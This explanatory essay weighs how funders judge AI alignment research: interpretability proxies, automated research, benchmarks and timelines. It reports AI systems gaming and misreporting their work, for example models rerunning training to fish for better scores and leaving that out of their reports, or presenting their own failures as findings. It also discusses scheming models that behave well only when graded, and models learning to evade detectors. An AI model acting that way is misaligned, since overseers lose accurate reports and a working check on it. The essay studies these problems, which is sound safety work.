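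But Lindsey's team did not follow this procedure. Its work on Sonnet began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help before then. Another project Lindsey supervised spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding anything. Google DeepMind attributes this success to unusually good research taste and early access to new models. A funder should therefore be slow to impose a two-week limit on people who have both, though it is a sensible default for everyone else.

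A proxy that is useful for checking the result of a project can also do harm if researchers optimise for it along the way. Several patterns stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests but didn't change its behaviour, so Lindsey's team had to keep looking. But if they had simply searched for whichever pattern produced the most blackmail, they would have learned nothing about how Sonnet behaves when it believes a situation is real.

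### Whether the result transfers

Success on a proxy task is weak support for a long-term bet if a modest change in conditions undoes it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, looked for such failures in probes that detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. Linear probes had been almost perfect at spotting harmful intent in short prompts, but existing designs performed poorly on much longer inputs. New designs fixed that problem, but the probes needed training on more varied data to handle other changes well. Google then used the findings when it put probes into Gemini. The change from laboratory to product was enough to break the first version, and it is much smaller than the change to an AI that can out-think its designers.

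Hidden goals need a different proxy. Researchers rarely know what a real model's hidden goals are, so they often train a model to have an odd behaviour instead and ask other people or AI systems to find it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Google DeepMind recommended this proxy task, but also wanted people to check how realistic the models were.

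Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made that check in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four interpretability methods still found the quirks much more easily in some models than in others. The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had worked them into part of the model's original training, which is probably closest to how a real model would acquire unwanted behavior. Larger models may differ, since these had only about a billion parameters each. But the results suggest that a tool that finds planted goals may succeed because of the way they were planted.

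A proxy can also stop working because models improve. Anthropic's alignment tests were a proxy for how Sonnet would behave in real use, and they stopped measuring this just as the score became perfect. A sudden perfect score should therefore make a funder more suspicious. Google DeepMind gives another example, a lie detector that catches only models that write down their intention to lie. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such models but miss a model that planned its lies more carefully.

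### The case for full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's post, Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. Gao's first argument compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can print messages at a few points and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger to watch each step, which often reveals several false assumptions at once. Full understanding would be most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be.

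Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models. Knowing why a method works lets people tell which changes would break it. If they know only that it has worked so far, they may get no warning before it fails. In response to this sort of argument, Google DeepMind says that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's if they arrive soon, and that much ambitious research does not carry over to new kinds of model either.

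The two sides agree that researchers need feedback, but Gao wants to measure understanding directly. One of Gao's tests replaces a feature's real activations with those that a written explanation of the feature would predict, and checks whether the model still works as well. Another removes everything outside the circuit, the set of parts that supposedly produces a behaviour, and checks whether the behaviour remains. These tests are much harder to pass than a reconstruction test. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time.

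Gao sees progress on this measure. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it does this by training new models with few connections, and it has not shown that the approach works on ordinary models. ARC's failure to understand a 432-parameter network suggests how hard that could be.

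One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in their head, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The reader thought that if Gao would settle for explanations merely better than today's, the ambitious programme looks much like the pragmatic one. Another reader thought full understanding might eventually achieve more, because developers who keep training models to satisfy a simple detector may teach them to evade it.

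Critics of the pragmatic approach also objected in 2026 that looking inside a model takes more effort than changing its prompt, yet researchers have to show that both methods improve the same score. The critics predicted that only projects that beat prompting would survive, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works, and that people would eventually stop asking whether they had.

There is some evidence that a method's score can improve without a better understanding of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies published in October, describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing its activations. The edit worked through a pathway that the model had not been using, so it succeeded even though the explanation behind it was wrong. That result could satisfy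 someone who wanted only to control the model, but not to predict what it would do next.

The same survey includes a result that favours the pragmatists. When the task was to make a model answer in a chosen language, steering its activations directly scored 84.5, while steering through an SAE scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

Engels and other members of the pragmatic team also reported in 2026 that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models, and that many of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from the stage of training in which it imitates example answers. Developers can act on results like these without understanding the whole network.

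Understanding how a model works has sometimes been useful too. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text, led to better designs for a rival type of network. But the benefit was to AI's capabilities, and it came from understanding one mechanism. The evidence so far counts much more against using SAEs to detect or change known concepts than against the goal of full understanding, because nobody has come close enough to that goal to test it.

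### Looking under the streetlight

A field that relies on proxies may neglect any problem that has none. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and leaves for another field. Bob picks an easier problem, produces something he can show people, and keeps his funding.

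Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that 60% of the first group and 10% of the second give up each year. After three years, about three are left on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones. These figures are invented, but the result would be the same whichever problems mattered more. The popularity of a research area is therefore poor evidence that it is important, though it isn't evidence that the area is unimportant either. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

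Wentworth also thinks that many researchers reach the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, and turn back to something easier without quite noticing. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist. A later reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth describes is sensible prioritisation, since it is a waste to work on a problem that nobody can make progress on. They can both be right about different researchers. A funder can ask someone who has chosen an easier problem what happened when they tried the harder one. Alice could answer in detail, but someone who turned back within seconds could not.

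Ngo made a related objection in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. Newton and Darwin could not have written a theory of change before they had their theories, and Ngo thinks that asking for one steers people away from important science. Like the Faraday example, these examples leave out all the curious people who found nothing. In the exchange that followed, Rohin Shah defended approaches such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, which might prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Ngo prefers research that would let people know in advance that it had worked. A funder who wants that assurance will get less of it from proxy tasks, however well the methods score.

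Google DeepMind agrees that part of the field should pursue open-ended science, though its team disagrees about how much. It advises postponing some problems until a good proxy exists. In 2025 its example was detecting deception in models that reason in strings of numbers rather than words, because nobody knew what such models would look like. Google DeepMind has since built DiffusionGemma, which passes numbers as well as words from one step of writing a text to the next, and Nanda and others have begun trying to interpret it. Waiting was reasonable here because the new model was safe to study, but it would be a bad policy for a problem that first appears in a system able to do serious harm.

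### Judging a proxy

The table applies six questions to the work on Sonnet 4.5, a fairly good proxy, and to the reconstruction score for SAEs, a poor one. The question about a method that should fail is often the easiest to answer, because a researcher can replace what the method has learned with random numbers and run the test again.

| Question | Revealing how Sonnet behaves outside tests | Rebuilding activations with an SAE |
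|---|---|---|
| Would success bring the eventual goal closer? | Probably, because later models will also recognise tests | Unclear, because nobody knows how small the error must be |
| Can an outsider see the benefit without learning the method's terms? | Yes, a safety test works again | No |
| Have the researchers tried the simplest method? | Yes, and it did at least as well as SAEs | Only after they changed to a different task, where linear probes won |
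| Does a method that should fail also score well? | Sometimes: certain patterns stop talk of tests but leave behaviour unchanged | Yes, partly random SAEs score nearly as well |
| Does the result survive a change of conditions? | Uncertain, since Gemini can misbehave even when it recognises a test | Poorly, since more useful information goes missing on unfamiliar prompts |
| What would show that the proxy has stopped working? | A model that recognises tests but hides this from the steering method | Better scores that bring no improvement on any other task, as happened in 2024 |

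## Judging conceptual research done by AI systems

When given a proxy to optimise, AI systems can now produce alignment research faster than anyone can check it. Chen and colleagues set teams of AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, each with its own public benchmarks. Experienced researchers had proposed methods for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human one in all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. The comparison favours the agents because they tried about 150 methods per problem, while the researchers could not revise theirs. The agents also produced far more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them, so people had to rely mostly on the benchmarks to check them.

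Conceptual research, which neither experiments nor formal proof can readily check, has no such benchmark, so somebody has to judge it by reading it carefully. Suppose a group writes 20 conceptual papers a year, five of them with a serious error. Its reviewers have time to read all 20 carefully and catch four of the five. If AI systems write 2,000 papers a year with the same error rate, those reviewers can still read only 20, and about 496 flawed papers get through instead of one. Even if the AI systems made serious errors a tenth as often, nearly 50 would get through. If the reviewers discarded every paper they had not read, they would lose 99% of the research.

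### Starting with work that experiments can check

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) proposes a way around this problem. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. In ordinary science, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, without seeing the answer afterwards. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism, where disagreements are far more persistent than in biology or physics. The alignment examples include logical induction and eliciting latent knowledge. People can check the proofs about logical induction, so the conceptual part is presumably the claim that its definitions matter for alignment.

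Carlsmith expects experimental alignment research to be relatively easy to automate, because people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology. Experimenters can also examine and alter any part of a model, and their experiments run at computer speed. Developers could then run a huge amount of this research to find out which ways of checking AI work are reliable, and use those on conceptual research. For example, they could have two AI systems debate a question whose answer the developers know, with one defending the true answer and the other a false one, and measure how often a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the true one.

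The plan works only if developers can automate the experimental research, and learn to trust it, without major conceptual advances that no experiment can check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can, but accepts that the case for trusting such a system would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many results into one estimate of the risk.

Commercial pressure should help, since companies also want AI to do biology and plan business strategy, where good work is also hard to recognise. However, they may learn to recognise it too late if they automate AI development first. Companies can also tolerate more mistakes in commercial work than in alignment. A company can run the training again if it misjudges a training method, but it may not get another chance if it misjudges the safety of a powerful system.

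### Judging the output and judging the process

Someone assessing a textbook on string theory can try to follow the arguments, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. They can also ask who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it, which is process-focused evaluation. Most judgements mix the two. For example, a detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but only if they also think the suspect probably couldn't have invented such a good story.

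A long, careful-looking paper used to show that someone had worked on it long and carefully. An AI system can produce a paper that looks the same in minutes, so the assessor learns less from it than if a person had written it, and needs to know more about the system.

Assessors can test how well an AI system's skill carries over from easier problems to harder ones. If they can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train the system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results are some evidence that it will also manage level 3. The test fails if the system is scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective), because it could behave well only when people can grade its work.

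A funder who relies on a researcher's track record is also judging the process. Track records are less useful for AI systems, because developers replace the systems every few months and a new version may fail in new ways.

### Conceptual judgement in ordinary science

One reader objected that ordinary science already depends on conceptual judgement, so nobody can automate it with experimental feedback alone. The reader had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The reader thought the lower figure measured how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating both experiments would only produce the same two numbers, so somebody has to suspect that one of them isn't measuring what it was meant to measure.

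Carlsmith agrees that science needs a lot of this kind of thinking, but defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by the skill it takes. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the definition because physicists could test it. Similarly, once an AI system suggests that the chemical is drifting away, biologists can design an experiment to test this.

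The reader replied that this works only when the system suggests something. A person can usually check a flaw that the system points out in a paper, but when it reports no flaws, nobody can check whether it missed any. Carlsmith answered that companies face the same difficulty when they ask AI for better model designs, so the difficulty is no special reason to expect alignment research to be harder to automate.

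That is a good answer about which research is harder, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular review. An AI review that finds no flaws is very weak evidence that the research is sound until the assessor knows how often the system misses flaws.

### Errors without sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute gives a more detailed warning in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that research done by AI systems could persuade developers to release a dangerous system even if none of those AI researchers is scheming.

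A task is "crisp" if experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like, but people are very good at telling whether a photograph contains one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is also systematically flawed. An example is deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about a much more capable one.

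Developers often train AI systems on human approval, so a system learns to avoid the mistakes that people notice. Suppose reviewers can recognise the errors in only 50 of 100 flawed papers. If training removes the errors from 45 of those 50 papers and from none of the others, 55 flawed papers remain, and reviewers will miss the errors in 50 of them. The research has improved, but the share of flawed papers that reviewers can catch has fallen from half to less than a tenth.

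This effect alone does not make AI research worse than human research, since the number of hidden errors has stayed the same, but Bowkis and colleagues give several other reasons why it could be worse. Training may reward a system for making weak work look convincing. AI systems make strange mistakes that reviewers don't expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Later systems may use arguments that no human can follow. They may also invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that relies on it.

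Human researchers make systematic errors too, but in most fields later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a developer might release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. Their argument, like Shimi's list, is weaker for someone who expects to be able to correct such a system.

### Correct papers and a wrong conclusion

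Developers have to combine the research into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. They can get this estimate wrong even if the papers contain no errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. An assessor who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident.

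Suppose, using invented figures, that the next system has a 50% chance of scheming. If the theory is right, each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result when the system is safe and a 30% chance when it is scheming. Suppose also that all ten papers report reassuring results. If we treat those results as independent, the likelihood ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, in favour of the system being safe, and the probability of scheming falls from 50% to about 0.002%.

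Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the system is scheming. The likelihood ratio becomes:

0.9¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 10

The probability of scheming is then about 9%, roughly 5,000 times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the papers. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would not bring it much below 9%, but one good test of the theory might.

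Papers may be connected in ways that are hard to see. For example, the AI researchers may be copies of one model with the same blind spots, and their human reviewers may share biases. These connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't will fail together. Assessors could ask an AI system to choose a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but then they would have to trust its choice.

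Carlsmith had accepted that this same step was conceptual, and thinks people may manage it without much AI help for the first automated researchers. Bowkis and colleagues think it could go badly wrong without anyone noticing.

### Proposed remedies

Since human approval is a poor training signal for these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to teach AI systems to do them well. Developers could train a system on an easier task and hope the skill carries over, or they could find some other way to judge the harder task. The first approach would require a much better understanding of how training generalises. For example, a system that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the system will learn their flaws.

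The alternative is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people evaluate work they could not judge alone. Most of these methods divide a hard question into easier ones or have AI systems debate it. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, and existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine the answers when their uncertainties are connected. Engineers who write safety cases have suggested mapping these connections as a network of probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues think this could help.

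They also suggest having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new papers, so that people would have much less to read. A second system would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions would indicate a better summary. However, if the original papers all shared an error, a summary that repeated it would still score well.

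Researchers can test several of these ideas now with questions that are hard for most people but easy for a specialist. They can give non-specialists different kinds of AI help, then have the specialist mark their answers. Carlsmith wants to automate this kind of experimental research first, so the two proposals are more compatible than their conclusions suggest.

### What current systems can judge

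In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, published a direct trial of AI systems on conceptual questions. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The index has three parts:

- Judging arguments (60% of the score). Models rate objections to short position texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the score is the correlation between a model's ratings and those of experts.
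- Consistency (20%). For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.
- Decision theory (20%). Models answer 407 multiple-choice questions, many about situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where it deals with copies of itself.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and about 91 is the highest realistic score. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly.

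These are good results, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, and a high score mostly means agreeing with one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments. Relying on one rater is less of a worry because other experts who rated some of the same arguments agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with people.

Models are much worse at choosing research projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time and every other model was close to chance, while the estimate for human experts was 77%. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

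The human figure also calls for caution. When the researchers first rated the proposals separately, they agreed only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the confident judgements. The benchmark was then limited to pairs of proposals with a large difference in score, so it covers the easiest choices, yet most models still failed.

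More thinking time helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but did not reliably help the other models. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) also reports that reasoning before answering did not usually improve models' ratings of 951 critiques.

Tests of whole projects show similar weaknesses. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The better result achieved 15% of the paper's gains after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and the other model left its repeats out of its report.

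Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted each of 11 tasks once, with about as much background as a new employee would get. The models did best at well-defined work like coding and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

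In that round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements for employees on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Stronger models were available by November, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

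Training on human judgements may make AI reviewers better. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better. But the scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained this way may learn that bias along with their expertise. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this sort of flawed training signal.

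### Checks an assessor can run

Carlsmith suggests planting errors and seeing who finds them, as do Bowkis and colleagues. An assessor could take papers that experts consider sound and change a definition halfway through, or count a piece of evidence twice. Some papers should stay unaltered, so that a reviewer who objects to everything doesn't look perceptive.

The results also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose they find 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, along with nine errors that nobody planted. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, those nine are about 60% of the real errors, so there were about 15 in total and the reviewers missed about six. The number missed is probably higher, since real errors may have survived training because people overlook them. The test would be more realistic if an AI system planted some of the errors and was told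 to hide them well.

Assessors can also test a system on questions that were answered only after the system was trained. For example, they could describe ARC's conjecture about total error to a system trained before December 2026 and ask whether it is true. Few conceptual questions have an answer as clear as this mathematical one. Carlsmith suggests using narrower questions on which specialists mostly agree, such as whether an objection is strong, as well as forecasts of events that have since happened.

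The system being tested must not already know the answer. Owen and Bye also gave their test to newer models that probably had the target paper in their training data, and the best score came from one of these, which searched the starting code for the technique by name. A comment on *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes checking for this by giving the model only a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall everything it can. Asking the same of a model trained before the paper came out shows how much could be guessed from the title.

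Assessments from several AI systems are useful only if the systems make different mistakes. Ten copies of one model are more like one reviewer asked ten times, and even models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Evaluators can measure how much the systems' mistakes overlap by planting errors in a paper and counting how many each system misses and how many they both miss. If two systems each miss 30% of the errors independently, they will both miss about 9% and together catch 91%. If they both miss 24%, adding the second system raises the catch rate only from 70% to 76%. In that case, a human specialist who rejects the research programme's premises may add more than another model.

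An AI reviewer might also favour work that its own model produced. Removing the author's name won't reliably prevent this, because models can recognise authorship from subtle clues in the text. The assessor can test for the bias by including human papers of known quality and checking whether the AI reviewer scores them too low.

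## Deciding how much to stake

A funder who has heard the case for a programme, weighed the intuition behind it and read the reviews may still think that it will probably not help but might. Dewey reached that position on HRAD in 2017, estimated the probability that it would help, and explained how large a programme that probability could justify.

### Dewey's 10%

Dewey considered a scenario in which HRAD was highly mature and researchers had done relatively little other work on alignment. Dewey thought HRAD would then have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI systems around the time they could first build advanced AI. The figure was low because early advanced AI seemed unlikely to fit HRAD's concepts, and because few of the AI researchers Dewey respected were enthusiastic. Dewey avoided a lower estimate because MIRI's researchers had thought carefully about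 AI risk for years and were much more optimistic, and Dewey thought it would be a mistake to give them only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth.

However, other research under way might find how to train AI systems to reason in ways that humans approve of, which would leave HRAD little to add. Dewey lowered the estimate to about 10% to account for this and used the lower figure for the funding decision.

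Even so, Dewey was keen to support some HRAD work. Other funders were much more likely to neglect HRAD than other alignment research, so a grant would make more difference. MIRI could also use money straight away, while grants for other safety research usually took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. But Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and AI risk, and HRAD attracted few such people.

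Dewey therefore wanted enough HRAD work to continue for its usefulness to become clearer and for other researchers to have a chance to come across it. MIRI was already about the right size for that, so Dewey was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Open Philanthropy made its larger grant later that year for other reasons, including the enthusiastic review of logical induction.

### Paying to find out

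The same credence can justify a small programme but not a large one. Suppose a programme would cost $20 million in total, has a 10% chance of mattering, and would be worth $150 million if it did. Its expected benefit is $15 million, so a funder who had to pay for all of it at once should refuse.

Suppose the funder can pay $2 million for a first stage and then decide whether to continue. The first stage has a 70% chance of producing an encouraging result if the programme matters and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of an encouraging result is 25%, and after such a result the probability that the programme matters is 28%. Continuing would then cost another $18 million for an expected benefit of $42 million, an expected net gain of $24 million. A 25% chance of that gain is worth $6 million, or $4 million after paying for the first stage.

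The first stage is worth paying for only because its result could change the funder's mind. If encouraging results were equally likely whether or not the research was useful, the funder would lose $2 million and learn nothing. Dewey's argument for continued work is weakest on this point. Much of Dewey's credence in HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the systems of 2017, and Dewey did not know how to get much evidence about HRAD's usefulness in that case. The best prospect for evidence was an attempt to describe an existing AI system in HRAD's terms, to see whether the description helped. A funder in Dewey's position should therefore have paid for that attempt rather than for HRAD research in general.

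### Chance of mattering, funding and time

A funder choosing between programmes has to combine several such judgements. Consider two imaginary programmes that cost the same and would do the same amount of good if they succeeded. Programme A has a 10% chance of mattering if researchers finish it, and a 90% chance that nobody else would fund it. For Programme B, the figures are 40% and 10%. If a grant makes no difference to a programme that someone else would have funded, their scores are:

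A: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

B: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04

A leads although it is four times less likely to matter. But research that arrives after the AI systems it was meant for is of little use. If A has a 20% chance of finishing in time and B has an 80% chance, the order changes:

A: 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.018

B: 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032

With these figures, A needs a chance of finishing in time of at least 36% to catch up with B.

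Multiplying like this can mislead if the factors depend on one another. Dewey thought HRAD was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would resemble current machine learning. An early arrival would therefore leave less time to finish HRAD and make the finished theory less useful. A funder should estimate the chance that the research will matter separately for an early and a late arrival, instead of multiplying overall figures.

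### Disagreement about how much time is left

Well-informed people now disagree greatly about the last factor. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest forecasts. Its forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

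Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project trace much of their disagreement to how likely AI is to improve itself rapidly without more computer chips. AI systems would find better algorithms, which would produce better AI systems, and so on. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that this loop will produce an enormous jump in ability within three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not.

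The two forecasts concern slightly different milestones, but they are far enough apart to reverse a funding decision. Suppose Programme A needs eight years and Programme B needs one. The chances below that each programme finishes in time are guesses that roughly fit each forecast.

| View of timing | A finishes in time | B finishes in time | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the AI Futures Project's | 5% | 50% | 0.0045 | 0.020 |
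| Close to Erdil's | 60% | 90% | 0.054 | 0.036 |

B is more than four times as good as A on the first view, while A is one and a half times as good as B on the second. A funder who gives the two views equal weight gets nearly equal values, 0.029 for A and 0.028 for B. Spending another month refining the 10% credence in A's theory might matter less than better estimating how long the research will take.

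Forecasts can also change a lot during a grant. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this by November had been less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. The main new evidence was one report by the evaluator METR on progress at Anthropic, so the forecast could easily change again.

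A long research programme can still be worthwhile even if advanced AI is forecast to arrive soon. AI systems may do eight years of human research in much less time, particularly if much of it consists of proofs. A government or an agreement between companies could also slow AI down. In both cases, the benefit depends on whether people have started on the right problem by the time the extra help or extra years arrive. This supports keeping a small team on a slow programme more than it supports expanding the programme now.

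### Hits-based giving

The usual defence of funding unlikely projects is that a few large successes can make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy called this "hits-based giving" in 2016 and said it would support work with more than a 90% chance of failing if the expected benefit was high enough. For example, it considered a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths to be as good as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

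This approach led Open Philanthropy to drop several rules that a cautious funder might follow. It did not insist on strong evidence, since ideas with strong evidence usually have funding already. It did not defer to expert opinion, although it would worry if no expert agreed with it. It also did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, and feared that requiring this would lead its staff to avoid good projects that were hard to explain.

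Open Philanthropy supported this with historical cases. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which people often credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. These stories may leave out many failures, as the story of Faraday does. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this, but said it had not picked its examples from a huge number of possibilities, because even before these gifts each funder would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. This is a reasonable answer, but a funder would still need to know how many other bets those philanthropists made and how they turned out.

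The arithmetic is also much less reliable for alignment theory than for the two imaginary grants, because both the 10% and the size of the prize are guesses. Suppose a funder considers 20 programmes that each have a 5% chance of success, and is equally likely to overestimate each chance as 10% or underestimate it as 2.5%. About ten will appear to have a 10% chance. If the funder supports only those, it will expect twice as many successes as it should, because it has selected the programmes it overestimated.

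Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, published in November 2025, is more cautious. It still accepts a high risk of failure, but acknowledges that the organization's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and that failed bets can have real downsides. It treats this as a practical reason to prefer less risky projects in some cases. The organization's staff also forecast the chances of success and track the results, which could eventually show how often their 10% bets succeed.

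Coefficient Giving now also wants projects to have clear goals and outputs that are easy to assess: "If we aren't sure what 'success' would look like, we don't fund the project." This could rule out a programme like MIRI's deconfusion work, whose researchers said they could not yet name the problem precisely. The rule protects a funder from programmes that could never be judged to have failed, but it may also exclude early work whose main product is a clear goal.

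### Dividing researchers between approaches

A funder can support several approaches rather than put everything into the best one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher explained in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that each extra researcher usually helps an approach less than the one before, so a community may do better by moving some researchers to an approach that is less likely to be right.

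For example, suppose there are ten researchers and two approaches, at most one of which is right. The first has a 60% chance of being right and the second has a 20% chance. Each researcher who joins the right approach halves the chance that it will remain unfinished. If all ten choose the first approach, the chance of success is about 60%. If six choose the first and four choose the second, it is about 78%:

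0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁶) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 0.78

If each researcher simply chose the approach most likely to be right, nobody would choose the second. Kitcher suggested that ambition could solve this. Suppose the researchers on the successful approach each have an equal chance of getting the credit. When nine people are on the first approach and one is on the second, anyone who switches to the second improves their own chance of credit. In this example, people stop switching when eight are on the first approach and two are on the second. That split gives a 75% chance of success and achieves most of the possible gain without anyone organising it.

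Kitcher assumed that researchers know how likely each approach is to succeed with a given number of people working on it, and how many people are working on each. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg argued in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011) that the attractive results depend heavily on these assumptions. Researchers who see only part of what others are doing may divide themselves badly among the approaches. A funder can often see more of the field than any one researcher, so it can partly correct this, but it still has to guess the probabilities.

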